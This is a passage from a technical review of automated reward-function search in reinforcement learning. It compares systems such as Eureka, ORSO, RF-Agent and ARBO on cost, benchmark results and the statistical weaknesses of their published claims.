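J measures success, w is a reward weight, and θ\* stands for the numbers in the converged policy network. Suppose a robot that moves at speed v has a return of w·v − v²/2. Its best speed is v = w, so raising w by 0.1 raises its speed by 0.1. If success is more likely at higher speeds, w should go up. In a real network, calculating how θ\* changes with w takes a lot of computation, and MORSE approximates it.

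This gradient is weak when the policy almost never succeeds, and following it can lead to a poor local peak. Xie and colleagues demonstrated the problem on a small task, balancing a pole on a cart while moving the cart right. The best weights from a grid search succeeded about 50% of the time. Gradient updates alone reached 30%, and adding a random restart after every five steps raised this to 50%.

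MORSE therefore jumps to new weights when progress stalls, with a probability that falls as the success rate rises. It favours weights unlike any it has tried. To measure novelty, it trains a small network to imitate another, fixed network on the weights tried so far. The imitation error is larger for unfamiliar weights. After a jump, MORSE also resets the policy.

On artificial test surfaces with a maximum of 1, MORSE averaged 0.87, random jumps 0.84 and gradient updates alone 0.66. Jumps don't help if the system picks the new weights badly. The cross-entropy method, which tries weights in batches of five and uses the best two to guide the next batch, averaged 0.59, lower than with no jumps. Xie and colleagues also tried Bayesian optimisation for choosing the restarts, and it did worse than the novelty measure. That need not contradict URDP's results, because a Gaussian process assumes a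 fairly smooth surface, and Xie and colleagues had found many separate peaks on the walking task.

On eight simulated robot tasks whose reward functions had two to nine terms, MORSE achieved success rates comparable to those of weights that experts had tuned by hand. Each run took less than 1.5 hours on one graphics card. However, Xie and colleagues set the success criteria by training a policy with the expert weights, recording its behavior and limiting quantities such as torque accordingly. For the three MuJoCo tasks, they chose criteria that this policy would meet more than 90% of the time. Such criteria left MORSE little room to outperform the expert weights and gave it a target that a designer with a new task would lack.

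MORSE can also discard good weights by judging them too early. When Xie and colleagues shortened the interval between jumps, the policy had no time to adapt, and promising weights looked poor. Longer intervals avoided this but allowed fewer jumps.

### When the best structure depends on the numbers

Write F(s, p) for the score of structure s with parameters p. Then

max over s and p of F(s, p) = max over s of [ max over p of F(s, p) ]

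so separating the two steps loses nothing, provided that the inner step finds the best numbers for every structure. No real search does that. It compares structures at whatever numbers they happen to have, and their order can change with the numbers. The humanoid program from the start of this section beats URDP's first program for the same task with the numbers from round 1 (2.27 against 1.43) and loses to it with any of the later ones.

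The Shadow Hand's faulty spin penalty is another case. Correcting only the sign in its exponent makes the penalty far too large, so a search that tested both versions with the original numbers would keep the wrong sign. But with a temperature of 1 and a weight of 0.02, the corrected penalty is 0.05 at ω = 1.5 and 0.40 at ω = 3.5, which is reasonable. A search could reach this version in one edit by changing the sign and both numbers together. *EvoNav* (2026), a system for robot navigation, allows such edits, since its language model can add terms, adjust weights and change functional forms in the same mutation step.

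Changing a weight can also change the reward function's structure. A weight of zero removes a term, and a negative weight turns a penalty into a reward. In its harder tests, MORSE searched weights between −1 and 1, so it had to find the sign of each weight as well as its size.

Training runs used for tuning can't be used to test new structures. Suppose one structure in ten is sound, and a sound structure works with one in five of the settings that a language model proposes. With 80 runs, testing 80 structures once each gives an 80% chance of finding a program that works. Testing eight structures with ten random settings each gives only a 53% chance, because most of the runs go to structures that can't work. A tuner that always finds working numbers for a sound structure would need to take only about five runs per structure to match the 80%.

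Fitting to comparisons has its largest potential advantage over Bayesian optimisation here. If R\*'s critics lead to working numbers for only half of the sound structures, but the fitting uses no training runs, the same 80 runs give a 98% chance.

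## The cost of a search and ways to reduce it

Most papers on automated reward search measure the size of a search in training runs, as the calculations above do. A search also takes simulator steps, computer time, calls to a language model and the hours of the people who set it up, and a method can reduce one of these by using more of another. In most of reinforcement learning, *sample* means one simulator step, but in work on reward search it often means a whole candidate reward function, and training with one can take 100 million steps.

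### Eureka's budget

One Eureka search takes up to 5 × 16 = 80 training runs. The published rewards are generally the best of five searches, so each took up to 400 runs. A single search takes a fifth as many runs but will usually produce a worse reward than the published one.

*RF-Agent* reports that searches on four graphics cards took an average of 9 hours for 80 candidates on the Isaac tasks and 40 hours for 512 candidates on the two-handed tasks. That is about 27 card-minutes per candidate on the Isaac tasks and 19 on the two-handed tasks. At the Isaac rate, 400 runs would take 180 card-hours, or just under two days on four cards.

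Fast simulators make the search practical. Isaac Gym computes the physics for many copies of the robot at once on a graphics card. One training run on a two-handed task has 100 million steps, each representing a sixtieth of a second. A single real robot would need 19 days of uninterrupted practice to test one candidate reward function, and 21 years to test 400. The simulator is roughly 1,500 times as fast as that robot.

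Other simulators are much slower. REvolve's driving experiments needed about 50 card-hours per candidate. At that rate, 400 runs would take 20,000 card-hours, or 52 days on 16 cards.

Elapsed time also depends on how many candidates can train in parallel. With 16 GPUs and one-hour runs, Eureka's 80 candidates take five hours, one for each round of 16. A search that waits for each result before writing the next candidate needs 80 hours to train 80 candidates, however many GPUs it has.

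Searches with the same number of runs can also take different amounts of time. On the ten two-handed tasks that *Beyond Scripted Search* shares with *RF-Agent*, Li and colleagues took an hour on average to test a candidate, ranging from 23 minutes for putting an object in a bucket to 134 minutes for the kettle. Their claim that one test takes hours on robot and power-grid tasks is exaggerated, since by their own figures the power grid took 11 minutes per candidate and only 2 of their 19 tasks averaged more than an hour and a half.

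Language-model fees are usually small next to this. *RF-Agent* reports fees of $0.18 with Eureka and $0.32 with its own method for a search on the running ant. None of these papers reports how long people spend describing the task and writing the code for F.

### Less training for poor candidates

Eureka trains every candidate for the full length, even one that has got nowhere by the halfway point. Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *ORSO*, treat the choice of what to train as a *bandit problem*. The name comes from a gambler who has to divide a fixed number of plays among slot machines with unknown payouts. Here each candidate is a machine, and one play is a short stretch of training:

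1. GPT-4 writes K reward programs, and each gets its own untrained policy.
2. A selection rule picks one candidate.
3. The system trains that candidate's policy for a hundredth of a normal training run, starting from where it last stopped.
4. It scores the policy with F, updates its records and goes back to step 2.

When the budget runs out, the system returns the policy with the best score and the reward used to train it. A candidate reward's score changes as its policy learns, so early scores can be misleading.

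The selection rule that worked best in their tests balances *regret*, the gap between the score of the best possible policy and the score actually reached, added up over all stretches of training. The rule keeps a number d for each candidate, an estimate of how fast its regret grows, and all candidates start with the same d. After n stretches, a candidate has the potential

φ = d·√n

and the rule always trains the candidate with the lowest potential. After each stretch, it checks whether

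(average score) + d/√n + (margin) < (best average score of any candidate, less its own margin)

where the margins allow for noise and shrink with more training. If so, the candidate is doing worse than its d can explain, and the rule doubles d.

Because the rule keeps the potentials roughly equal, a candidate's share of the training is proportional to 1/d², so each doubling of d cuts the share to a quarter of what it would have been. If three candidates have d in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4 throughout a budget of five full runs, or 500 stretches, they get about 381, 95 and 24 stretches, instead of 167 each under an equal split. The worst candidate still gets an occasional turn, so a slow starter can recover if the budget lasts long enough.

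Zhang and colleagues prove a limit on what this rule can lose. With probability 1 − δ, the total regret of each candidate is at most

6·d\*·√(n\* + 1) + 5c·√( (n\* + 1)·ln(K·ln T / δ) )

Here n\* is the number of stretches the best candidate has received, d\* is its true regret rate, T is the total number of stretches and c is a constant. The bound grows with the square root of n\*, so the average loss per stretch shrinks as training goes on. It applies to each candidate separately, so the total over K candidates can be K times as large. If no candidate is good, d\* is large and the bound is weak.

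The proof assumes that one candidate leads all the way. After any equal amount of training, its accumulated score must be at least as high as every other candidate's, and its average score must never fall. That excludes the case that makes the problem hard, in which one reward looks best early on and levels off, and a slower one overtakes it. (An earlier and looser bound for the same rule doesn't need this assumption.)

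Zhang and colleagues tested ORSO on six Isaac Gym tasks, with sets of 4, 8 or 16 candidates and total budgets of 5, 10 or 15 full training runs. At the largest budget, ORSO's policies scored 56% higher on average than those from a search that trains every candidate to the end. The full-training search needed up to eight graphics cards to match the human baseline as quickly as ORSO did on one. These times are estimates based on how long one training update takes.

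Even crude selection rules, such as trying every candidate for a while and then continuing with only the best one, did much better than full-length training. Much of the saving therefore probably comes from not finishing runs that are going badly. The choice of rule mattered more for the running ant with 48 or 96 candidates, where the greedier rules often settled on a poor reward while the regret-balancing rule kept finding a good one.

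The 56% comes from tests with very small budgets, though, in which a full-length search could finish at most 15 runs, compared with Eureka's usual 80. ORSO's advantage may shrink when the budget is large enough for a full-length search to test every candidate. ORSO also needs scores that differ early in training. If every policy scores zero for the first half of its training, no selection rule can use scores to choose between candidates during that time.

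### Reusing experience and policies

After a training run, Eureka keeps the score and the log but does not reuse the policy or the millions of steps of experience it collected. *LaRes* describes a system that keeps this experience in a buffer shared by all policies. Each step is stored with the rewards that all the current reward programs would have given it.

The policies of different candidate reward programs can learn from the same simulated step, so the simulator has to compute it only once. Suppose a step leaves a gripper 0.45 metres from its goal. A program that returns minus the distance gives this step a reward of −0.45, and one that returns exp(−2·distance) gives it 0.41. When the language model revises a program, the system recalculates that program's rewards for the old steps, which takes far less time than simulating new ones.

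*LaRes* claims better sample efficiency than strong baselines, but its abstract doesn't give the size of the saving. The method requires an algorithm that can learn from steps taken by another policy. PPO, the algorithm used for most of the robot results in this field, learns only from recent steps of its own policy.

Another option is to reuse the policy itself. In 2025 Huang, Chang and colleagues, in *Efficient Language-instructed Skill Acquisition via Reward-Policy Co-Evolution*, presented a system called ROSKA that starts each candidate's policy from a blend of the best policy so far and a random one:

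θ = α·θ_best + (1 − α)·θ_random

where θ stands for the weights of the policy network. With α = 1 the new policy is a copy of the old one, and with α = 0 it starts from scratch. A copy can already run or grip, but a network that has trained for a long time under one reward may adapt slowly to another. ROSKA therefore chooses α by Bayesian optimisation, with a short burst of training for each of 12 trials, and then trains the chosen blend properly.

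Huang and colleagues measured cost in simulator data and compared the scores with Eureka's:

| System | Simulator data | Running ant | Running humanoid | Shadow Hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eureka | 100% | 10.2 | 7.2 | 9.5 |
| ROSKA | 56% | 10.7 | 7.2 | 13.7 |
| ROSKA | 74% | 10.9 | 7.1 | 14.4 |
| ROSKA | 89% | 12.0 | 9.1 | 24.3 |

ROSKA matched or beat Eureka on these three tasks with 44% less data. Both systems ran five rounds of six candidates, so Eureka had 30 candidates instead of its usual 80.

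Longer training may explain much of the gain, because ROSKA's final policy has usually trained through several rounds and Eureka's through only one. When Huang and colleagues set α to 1 throughout, so that every policy started as a plain copy, the Shadow Hand score was 21.6. Copying alone therefore accounts for about four fifths of ROSKA's lead on that task. On the humanoid, copying made the results worse, with an average score of 6.2 and wide variation between runs. A fairer comparison would continue training Eureka's best policy until it had used as much data as ROSKA's.

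ROSKA's final reward is also less reusable than Eureka's. Eureka returns a reward that has trained a policy from scratch, whereas ROSKA's only had to improve a policy that was already good, so it may be of little use for training a new robot from scratch.

### Checking a reward without training

Some candidates are bad enough to reject without any training. CARD, another system in which a language model writes reward code, checks whether new programs give more reward to successful stored trajectories than to failed ones.

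The hovering gripper shows how such a check could work. The reward program gives 10 for arrival and 0.11 per step of hovering, with a discount factor of 0.99. Suppose the stored trajectories include one in which the gripper arrives after 20 steps without hovering, and one in which it hovers for 400 steps. The first has a return of 8.2 and the second has a return of 10.8. Because the program ranks the failure higher, the system can send the program back for revision immediately.

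The check takes almost no computing, so the saving is roughly the share of candidates that fail it. But it only catches faults that appear in the recordings. If no stored trajectory contains hovering, the faulty program passes. The check also doesn't show whether an untrained policy will learn anything from a reward. A plain success signal ranks every success above every failure, so it passes, but it is nearly useless for training the Shadow Hand from scratch.

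### A tree of past candidates

A search can also use fewer training runs by choosing candidates better. *RF-Agent* uses *Monte Carlo tree search*, a method best known from programs that play Go. Each node is a candidate, stored with its score, its training log and a short description of its idea. Revisions of a candidate become its children.

To decide which candidate to revise, the system starts at the top of the tree and repeatedly moves to the child with the highest value of

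(Q − Q_min)/(Q_max − Q_min) + λ·[ √( 2·ln(N_parent + 1)/N ) + σ(v) ]

Q measures how well the child and its descendants have scored, and the first fraction rescales it to between 0 and 1. N is the number of visits to the child, so the square root is large for branches that the search has seldom tried. The last term comes from the language model, which describes how an expert would do the task and rates how well the program fits that description, from −1 to 1. The function σ converts the ratings into positive weights. This term guides the search when every early candidate scores zero. The factor λ starts at 0.4 and falls to zero, so the search gradually shifts from exploring to improving what works.

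For example, suppose a parent has 60 visits and two children with equal model ratings. The first child has a rescaled Q of 0.8 and 40 visits, and the second has 0.5 and 4 visits. With λ = 0.4, their scores without the ratings are 0.98 and 1.07, so the search explores the second child despite its lower Q. With λ = 0.2, the scores are 0.89 and 0.79, and the search stays with the first.

After training, the system updates each candidate above the new ones:

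Q ← 0.3·Q + 0.7·(highest Q among its children)

A program's score rises from 0.2 to 0.62 if one of its revisions scores 0.8. A weak program can therefore stay in the search if it leads to a good one.

Each time the search revises a candidate, the language model writes eight new programs with five types of edit:

| Edit | Programs | What the model works from |
|---|---|---|
| Change the structure | 2 | The candidate and its training log |
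| Change the parameters | 2 | The candidate and its training log |
| Crossover | 2 | The candidate and some of the best programs in the tree |
| Path reasoning | 1 | The candidate and the series of revisions that led to it |
| Different thought | 1 | The candidate and random programs, which the new one must not resemble |

*RF-Agent* tested the method on 17 tasks. On the seven Isaac tasks, with 80 candidates each and GPT-4o as the model, the average human-normalised score was 2.68, against 2.00 for Eureka and 2.03 for REvolve. The cabinet-opening task, where the human baseline is very weak, accounts for about four fifths of the lead over Eureka. Without that task, the averages are 1.34 for RF-Agent and 1.19 for Eureka. With the smaller GPT-4o-mini they are 1.25 and 0.83, so the search strategy seems to matter more when the model is weaker.

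*RF-Agent*'s method outperformed the other two methods on most of the ten two-handed tasks, with each method using GPT-4o-mini and 512 candidates. It also led on two new tasks, in which the ant robot had to lie down on its back or run to a checkpoint and return. Because these tasks were new, the model is less likely to have just been reproducing published reward code.

An ablation on the ant and on a robot hand supports mixing the edit types. With only the first two types, scores fell by 18% on the ant and 16% on the hand. Leaving out only the "different thought" edit lowered scores by 2% on both, which is well within the variation between runs.

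*RF-Agent* acknowledges that its method doesn't reduce the number of training runs. The method used as many as Eureka and produced better rewards. It would need fewer runs if the search could be stopped early and still match Eureka, but the paper's main results compare scores at equal budgets.

### An agent that reads the whole record

*RF-Agent*'s method stores every candidate but uses fixed rules to choose at most a handful of them for a prompt. In September 2026 Li and colleagues proposed letting the language model choose instead. In their system, ARBO, the model works as a coding agent, so it can run commands and search and edit files over many steps before it answers.

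The agent's workspace contains a log of every candidate with its score, the training curve of each reward term and any error message. It also contains a file of the agent's notes on what went wrong and what to try next. In each round, the agent looks up the records it needs, writes a batch of new candidates and updates its notes. A program outside the workspace then trains the policies and adds the results to the log. The agent can't start training runs itself or change the recorded scores.

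ARBO still follows one fixed rule for when to try new reward structures. It spends the first five rounds on structurally different rewards and then refines the best one. After 20 rounds without improvement, it tries up to five rounds of new structures.

Li and colleagues motivate the design with the 77% of tree-search candidates that neither improved the best score nor entered a later prompt. (They counted 684 candidates, but seven full searches of 128 would have produced 896, so some of the searches were shorter or their logs have gaps.)

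The 77% is less of a problem than it looks, because a search can evidently ignore most of its past candidates and still do fairly well. Eureka carries forward only one program from each batch, so later prompts leave out about 94% of its candidates with batches of 16 and 75% with batches of four. Li and colleagues ran Eureka with batches of four, and it still did better than the tree search in their comparison.

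Ablations give more direct evidence. When Li and colleagues removed the log, ARBO did worse on all four tasks they tried, and the loss was larger than when they removed the notes. Letting a standard retrieval method pick the records for the agent usually did less harm than removing the log, but still limited the gains. The manipulation task in this test was placing an object in a bucket, where ARBO had its largest lead over Eureka, so the effect may be smaller on other tasks.

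With ARBO, the language model processes about 177,000 input tokens (word fragments) per candidate and generates about 22,000, compared with 3,900 and 3,500 with Eureka. At the example prices in *RF-Agent*, $0.60 per million input tokens and $2.40 per million output tokens, a search of 128 candidates costs about $20 with ARBO and $1.40 with Eureka. If each candidate trains for an hour on one card, at 50 cents an hour, the extra $19 would pay for 38 more training runs. Training still costs more than the language model, but the model's fees are no longer negligible.

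ARBO's savings may not combine well with ORSO's, because ARBO's agent diagnoses a reward from full training curves and ORSO would cut most of them short. Neither paper tests the combination.

### Six methods on the same ten tasks

Li and colleagues ran ARBO and five other methods on the ten two-handed tasks. Each method had a budget of 128 training runs per task and used the same backbone model, MiniMax-M2.7. One of the five, ShinkaEvolve, is a general system for evolving programs and wasn't designed for rewards.

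| Method | Average success | Worst task | Tokens read per candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARBO | 0.918 | 0.603 | 177,000 |
| Eureka | 0.792 | 0.527 | 3,900 |
| ShinkaEvolve | 0.741 | 0.330 | 19,200 |
| RF-Agent | 0.707 | 0.170 | 10,800 |
| REvolve | 0.655 | 0.298 | 3,900 |
| R\* | 0.640 | 0.000 | 3,400 |

The 29.9% gain reported for ARBO in the abstract is relative to the mean of the other five methods, 0.707. Its gain over Eureka, the strongest of them, is about 16%. ARBO also needed fewer training runs. In each of Li and colleagues' three task groups (easy, medium and hard), ARBO's average after 64 candidates was higher than any other method's after 128. If that holds elsewhere, ARBO saves at least half of the training runs.

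The second row of the table is more surprising because Eureka, the oldest of the six, did better than REvolve, R\* and RF-Agent, whose papers all present them as improvements on it. In *MLREF*'s tests, which used a different backbone model, Eureka and RF-Agent also performed almost equally on ten two-handed tasks. Two separate teams have therefore failed to reproduce RF-Agent's clear lead on such tasks.

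This doesn't prove that Eureka is the better method. It beat RF-Agent on six tasks and lost on four, and its higher average comes mostly from the door-closing and block-stacking tasks. The conditions also differed from those in *RF-Agent*, which used a weaker model and four times as many candidates. Li and colleagues ran Eureka in batches of four, which gave it 32 rounds of revision for its 128 candidates, compared with eight rounds at its usual batch size of 16. The smaller batches may work better than the setting its designers chose.

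R\*'s last place is especially doubtful. Its designers released no code, so Li and colleagues rebuilt it from the paper. Their version scored 0.000 on one of the catching tasks, where every other method reached at least 0.37. That score looks more like a failed or unfinished run than a typical result. Without that task, R\* averages 0.711, ahead of REvolve and just behind RF-Agent.

The table has other weaknesses as well:

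- Every candidate had one training run, always with the same random seed, and Li and colleagues report no repeat searches. The scores don't show how much a second search would differ.
- Each score is the best of up to 128 results, so it includes some luck. Li and colleagues retrained the winning rewards with five other seeds but present the results only as training curves.
- Some searches ended before they had used all 128 runs. The table includes their scores without marking which ones they are.

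Noise of this kind can easily reverse a result on one task. ARBO beat Eureka by 28 percentage points on block stacking, little more than the standard deviation of 24 points in *MLREF*'s tests. Still, ARBO did better than Eureka on nine tasks and tied on the tenth. If the two were equally good, ARBO would win all nine untied tasks about one time in 500. Its lead over Eureka in this setting is probably real, but the size of the lead is uncertain, since placing and stacking objects account for almost 60% of it. The result also comes from a single preprint by the team that built ARBO, and they compared the methods using only one backbone model.

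### Other domains and weaker models

Li and colleagues repeated the comparison on three other kinds of task. In the power-grid task, a policy has to keep a small simulated grid running for four weeks by switching lines and adjusting generators. ARBO scored 2.9 times the average of the other methods. Its policy completed the most of the 16 test scenarios, ShinkaEvolve's completed a few, and the other methods' policies completed none.

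The ratio of 2.9 isn't very meaningful, because the zero on this scale is a convention. A policy scores −100 for an immediate blackout, 0 for doing as well as no intervention and 100 for ideal operation. Scores of 60 and 20, for example, have a ratio of 3, but measured from the blackout they would be 160 and 120, a ratio of 1.3. The number of completed scenarios is better evidence. Each policy also trained for only 10,240 steps, little more than one scenario of 8,064, so the test strongly favours rewards that produce results quickly.

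For traffic lights, ARBO scored 0.95 times the other methods' average, and all methods finished at nearly the same level. In four walking tasks for legged robots, ARBO was ahead early, but the others made up most of the difference by the end of the 72-run budget.

Li and colleagues conclude that reading the full history helps most when feedback is sparse. In traffic control, delays provide feedback at every step, so even a simple search gets useful information from each candidate. On the power grid, most candidates fail, and the search has to identify the cause. The ablations fit this explanation. Removing or replacing parts of ARBO reduced its gain by an average of 6% on traffic, 19% on walking, 35% on manipulation and 58% on the power grid. But these are only four domains, and they differ in many ways besides how sparse the feedback is.

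ARBO also depends on a capable backbone model. Li and colleagues tried four alternatives to MiniMax-M2.7 and got poor results with two: MiniMax-Text-01, which doesn't reason step by step before it answers, and a compressed version of Qwen3-32B that they ran on their own machine. With MiniMax-Text-01, the search on most tasks used up its budget without finding a reward that trained a successful policy or beat the reference reward. RF-Agent, which searches by fixed rules, did well on the Isaac tasks with GPT-4o-mini, a small model without step-by-step reasoning, so a scripted search may be the safer choice for anyone limited to such a model.

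## Do searched rewards train better policies than human ones?

Rankings of search methods, such as ARBO's lead over Eureka, don't show whether any of the methods beats a human-written reward. The best-known evidence on that still comes from the Eureka paper itself. Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks with 10 robots and report that it outperformed the human rewards on 83% of the tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%.

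### Eureka against the benchmark rewards

Nine of the tasks come from the Isaac suite and range from balancing a pole on a cart to turning a cube with the Shadow Hand. The other 20 need two hands. Eureka did at least as well as the human baseline on all nine Isaac tasks and on 15 of the two-handed ones. That makes 24 of 29, or 83%, so ties are counted as wins in the headline figure.

Eureka may have lost some of those five because of the task descriptions. In all four door tasks, including DoorCloseInward, the description given to GPT-4 states the opposite goal from the task's name. GPT-4 could discover the mistake only from the scores, whereas the people who wrote the human rewards had designed the tasks themselves.

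Ma and colleagues trained five new policies on the winning reward from each search and five on the human reward. The paper's confidence intervals come from these policies (100 per method on the two-handed tasks), so they describe how much the results would vary if the policies were retrained on the same rewards. The results could vary more if the searches were rerun and produced different rewards.

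Eureka also beat the official human-written reward for a humanoid in MuJoCo, an older simulator. The policy trained with Eureka's reward reached a speed of 7.68, compared with 5.92 for the policy trained with the human one. This is only one task, but a 30% gain in speed is easier to interpret than a normalised score.

Ma and colleagues also say that manual reward engineering could not previously solve pen spinning, in which the Shadow Hand twirls a pen through a fixed series of positions. Their experiment doesn't test that claim, because no person wrote a competing reward for the task. A policy trained first to turn the pen to random orientations and then on the spinning sequence spun the pen for many cycles, while a policy trained on the sequence from the start didn't complete one. Both learned from the same Eureka reward, so the result shows the value of training in stages.

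### What an average improvement of 52% means

The improvement is measured in human-normalised score, which is the searched reward's lead over the sparse reward divided by the gap between the human and sparse rewards. In each row of the made-up example below, the policy trained on the searched reward succeeds 25 percentage points more often than the one trained on the human reward.

| Sparse | Human | Searched | Score |
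|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 75% | 1.5 |
| 0% | 10% | 35% | 3.5 |
| 0% | 2% | 27% | 13.5 |
| 40% | 50% | 75% | 3.5 |
| 60% | 50% | 75% | 1.5 |

The third score is nine times the first because the human reward hardly improves on the sparse one, which makes the denominator tiny. The denominator is also tiny in the fourth row, even though the human reward there trains a fairly good policy. If the human and sparse rewards did equally well, the score would be infinite or undefined.

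In the last row, the human reward does worse than the sparse one, so it scores −1 instead of the usual 1. A searched reward that reached 55% would score −0.5 and look like a failure, even though it beat the human reward. This could happen on tasks where F is dense enough to learn from directly, such as running.

Ma and colleagues knew about the outliers and limited each task's score to between 0 and 3 before averaging over all 29 tasks. Without the limit, the cabinet program's score of 11.98 would alone have raised the improvement by 31 percentage points.

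Even with the limit, the average doesn't describe a typical task. The 52% improvement is an average score of 1.52, and the average would be about the same, 1.55, if eight tasks reached the limit of 3 and the other 21 only matched the human reward. On a task where the sparse reward never succeeds and the human reward succeeds 11% of the time, a searched reward reaches the limit by succeeding 33% of the time. If the human reward instead succeeds 60% of the time, even a perfect policy scores only 1.67. The average therefore depends heavily on how many human baselines were poor.

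### Different numbers, not necessarily different ideas

On the Isaac tasks, Eureka's rewards mostly correlate weakly with the human ones. Ma and colleagues measured this by collecting every step from a training run with a Eureka reward, computing both rewards for each step, and taking the Pearson correlation. The correlation tended to be lower on tasks with more state variables. Ma and colleagues suggest that human rewards are further from optimal on hard tasks, which leaves more room for a search to find a different and better reward.

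But rewards for complicated robots also tend to have more terms, and two people who wrote such rewards independently would probably produce less similar numbers too. The measure itself is also a poor test of whether two rewards want the same behaviour. The cabinet program shows why. It has three terms, two for how close the gripper and its fingers are to the handle, and one for how far the drawer is open:

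exp(20·x)

The two closeness terms never exceed 1, while the exponential drawer term is about 2,440 at x = 0.39, where the task counts as solved. A reward equal to x, the drawer opening, would rank any two openings in the same order as the drawer term. But if the openings were spread evenly between 0 and 0.39, the correlation between that reward and the drawer term would be only 0.76, because a few very large values dominate the exponential.

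That effect doesn't explain the cabinet program's correlation of −0.30 with the human reward. Potential-based shaping can affect the correlation more, since it can change the reward at every step without changing the best policy. A low correlation is good evidence that Eureka didn't just copy the human reward, but weak evidence that it found new principles of reward design, particularly as the low correlation in one of the printed examples is at least partly due to a likely mistake with quaternions.

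### One search or the best of several

Suppose that a single Eureka search had only a 30% chance of beating the human reward, the same on every task. The best of five independent searches, which is what Ma and colleagues generally reported, would then beat it with a probability of

1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.83

or on 83% of the tasks. Real tasks differ in difficulty, so this isn't an estimate of how often one Eureka search wins. But it means that the headline result is compatible with a search that usually loses.

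In *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, Cardenoso and Caarls (2025) tested single searches directly. They ran Eureka and their own system, LEARN-Opt, ten times each on five tasks: balancing a pole, hovering a quadcopter, making the ant and the humanoid run, and opening the cabinet. The human baselines were the default rewards in IsaacLab, the successor to Isaac Gym. Each search tried 40 candidates and used gpt-4.1-nano, a small, cheap model.

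Averaged over the ten searches, LEARN-Opt and Eureka both did worse than the human reward on all five tasks. The best of LEARN-Opt's ten rewards beat the human reward on the pole, ant and cabinet tasks. Eureka failed almost completely on the cabinet, where it had once scored 11.98. Neither system found a reward for the humanoid that consistently beat the human one.

The small model may be responsible for some of these failures, and the human rewards for the same robots may differ in quality between Isaac Gym and IsaacLab. The study therefore doesn't refute the original result, but it does show how much repeating the search can matter. Ten searches of 40 candidates take 400 training runs, the same number as five full Eureka searches, and a user who could run only one of the ten would on average have done better with the default reward.

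LEARN-Opt's wins also depend on a favourable method of choosing the best search. The system's main advantage is that nobody has to supply F. A language model writes three small evaluation programs from a description of the robot and the goal, and the programs vote on the candidates. But Cardenoso and Caarls picked the best of the ten finished searches with metrics they had written themselves, such as average forward speed. They also reported its score on the same four training runs they had used to pick it. A user without a metric could not choose among the ten rewards this way.

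Other reruns of Eureka also had less favorable results than the original. In *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process*, Eureka led the human rewards by only one percentage point on the two-handed tasks. In the driving test by Hazra and colleagues, the ratings imply that judges would prefer the policy from Eureka with automatic feedback over the one from the expert-written reward in about 52% of comparisons. Eureka did better on the other tasks in both papers.

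All of these tests took place in simulation. In 2024 some of Eureka's developers extended the approach to physical robots with DrEureka. Its language model writes the reward and also chooses how widely to vary friction, mass and other physical properties in the simulator during training, so that the policy can cope with conditions the simulator gets wrong. How well the policy works on the real robot depends on both choices. Showing that the reward itself is better than a human design would therefore require training with both rewards under the same variations in physics.

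### Rewards for tuning an optimiser

*READY* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026, not the group that developed ROSKA) applied reward search outside robotics, to black-box optimisation. This means looking for the lowest point of a function by trying inputs and observing the outputs. In the three methods the paper studies, reinforcement learning trains a policy that changes the optimiser's settings, or switches between algorithms, during a run. The reward measures how well the optimiser is doing.

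The human baselines are the rewards that the inventors of the three methods wrote for them. After the search, Huang and colleagues trained policies fully on the winning rewards and tested them over 51 runs on each of 16 functions. READY's rewards led to a lower average cost than the human ones in 36 of 48 cases. The size of the gain varied a lot between the methods (the medians are worked out here from the printed averages):

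| Method | What the policy controls | Functions with a lower cost under READY | Median change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEDQN | How new trial points arise | 14 of 16 | −8.5% |
| RLEPSO | The parameters of a particle swarm | 10 of 16 | −2% |
| RLDAS | Which algorithm runs | 12 of 16 | −1.5% |

Many of the differences are well within the noise. On one function, RLDAS averaged 0.128 with READY's reward and 0.137 with the human one, but the standard deviation across runs was about 0.15 for both. The order could easily reverse in another 51 runs.

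The paper also ran Eureka and two general systems for evolving programs. With RLEPSO, the human reward had a better average rank than the rewards from all three, and only READY's reward ranked higher. A search doesn't reliably beat a human reward, even with the same metric and many candidates to test.

READY has two advantages over the human rewards. It starts from the human reward and admits another program to the initial population only if it scores better, so the search can build on whatever the human designers got right. It also appears to choose candidates by their scores on the 16 test functions, because the paper's formula for a candidate's score averages over the test set. The final evaluation uses the same test suite. The paper calls these functions unseen, which is true of policy training, since that uses eight others. New runs remove the luck of individual runs, but the chosen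 rewards may still happen to suit these 16 functions.

A transfer test gives somewhat better evidence. A language model adapted the reward found for DEDQN to a method that had played no part in the search. The adapted reward lowered the cost on 13 of 16 functions compared with that method's own reward, and a second transfer improved 11 of 16. The functions were still the same, but the search hadn't tuned these rewards to the new learners. This is encouraging, given how poorly rewards carried over between learners in the grid world of Booth and colleagues. The results were uneven, though, with the cost falling by 99.99% on one function and more than doubling on another.

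### Rewards for maths problems

In *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2026) used a search to train Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, on GSM8K, a collection of primary-school maths word problems. The language model is the policy, each action is the next piece of text, and the reward scores the finished answer.

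The human baseline consists of three hand-written rewards. Two check that the model puts its reasoning and its solution in separate marked blocks. The third compares the solution with the correct answer and gives 3 for an exact match, smaller amounts for near misses and −1.5 for a wrong number. Another language model, Kimi K2, wrote 50 more reward programs in five rounds, and after each round it received a ranked list of all the results so far. Each program was added to the three base rewards. The search took about 40 hours on one graphics card.

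Ahmadi and colleagues ranked the candidates by F1, a measure that usually balances two kinds of error. With their definitions, where every question ends in a right answer, a wrong answer or no readable answer, it simplifies to

F1 = 2a / (1 + a)

where a is the share of questions the model gets right. F1 therefore always ranks models in the same order as plain accuracy, which is easier to read:

| Rewards in training | Accuracy |
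|---|---|
| Three base rewards | 43.8% |
| Base rewards and the best single candidate | 64.9% |
| Base rewards and the top three candidates | 58.5% |
| Base rewards and one strong candidate from each round | 66.0% |
| Base rewards and five candidates drawn at random | 2.4% |

The 22-point gain is large. Two more training runs with the same five candidates gave 65.2% and 62.7%, so the gain wasn't due to a lucky run.

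The best single candidate is very simple. It counts the lines in the reasoning block and pays 1, 2 or 3 points for one, two, or three or more lines, without checking whether anything in them is right. A likely reason that this helps lies in GRPO, the learning algorithm. GRPO samples four answers to each question and scores each one against the group:

(reward − group average) / (group standard deviation)

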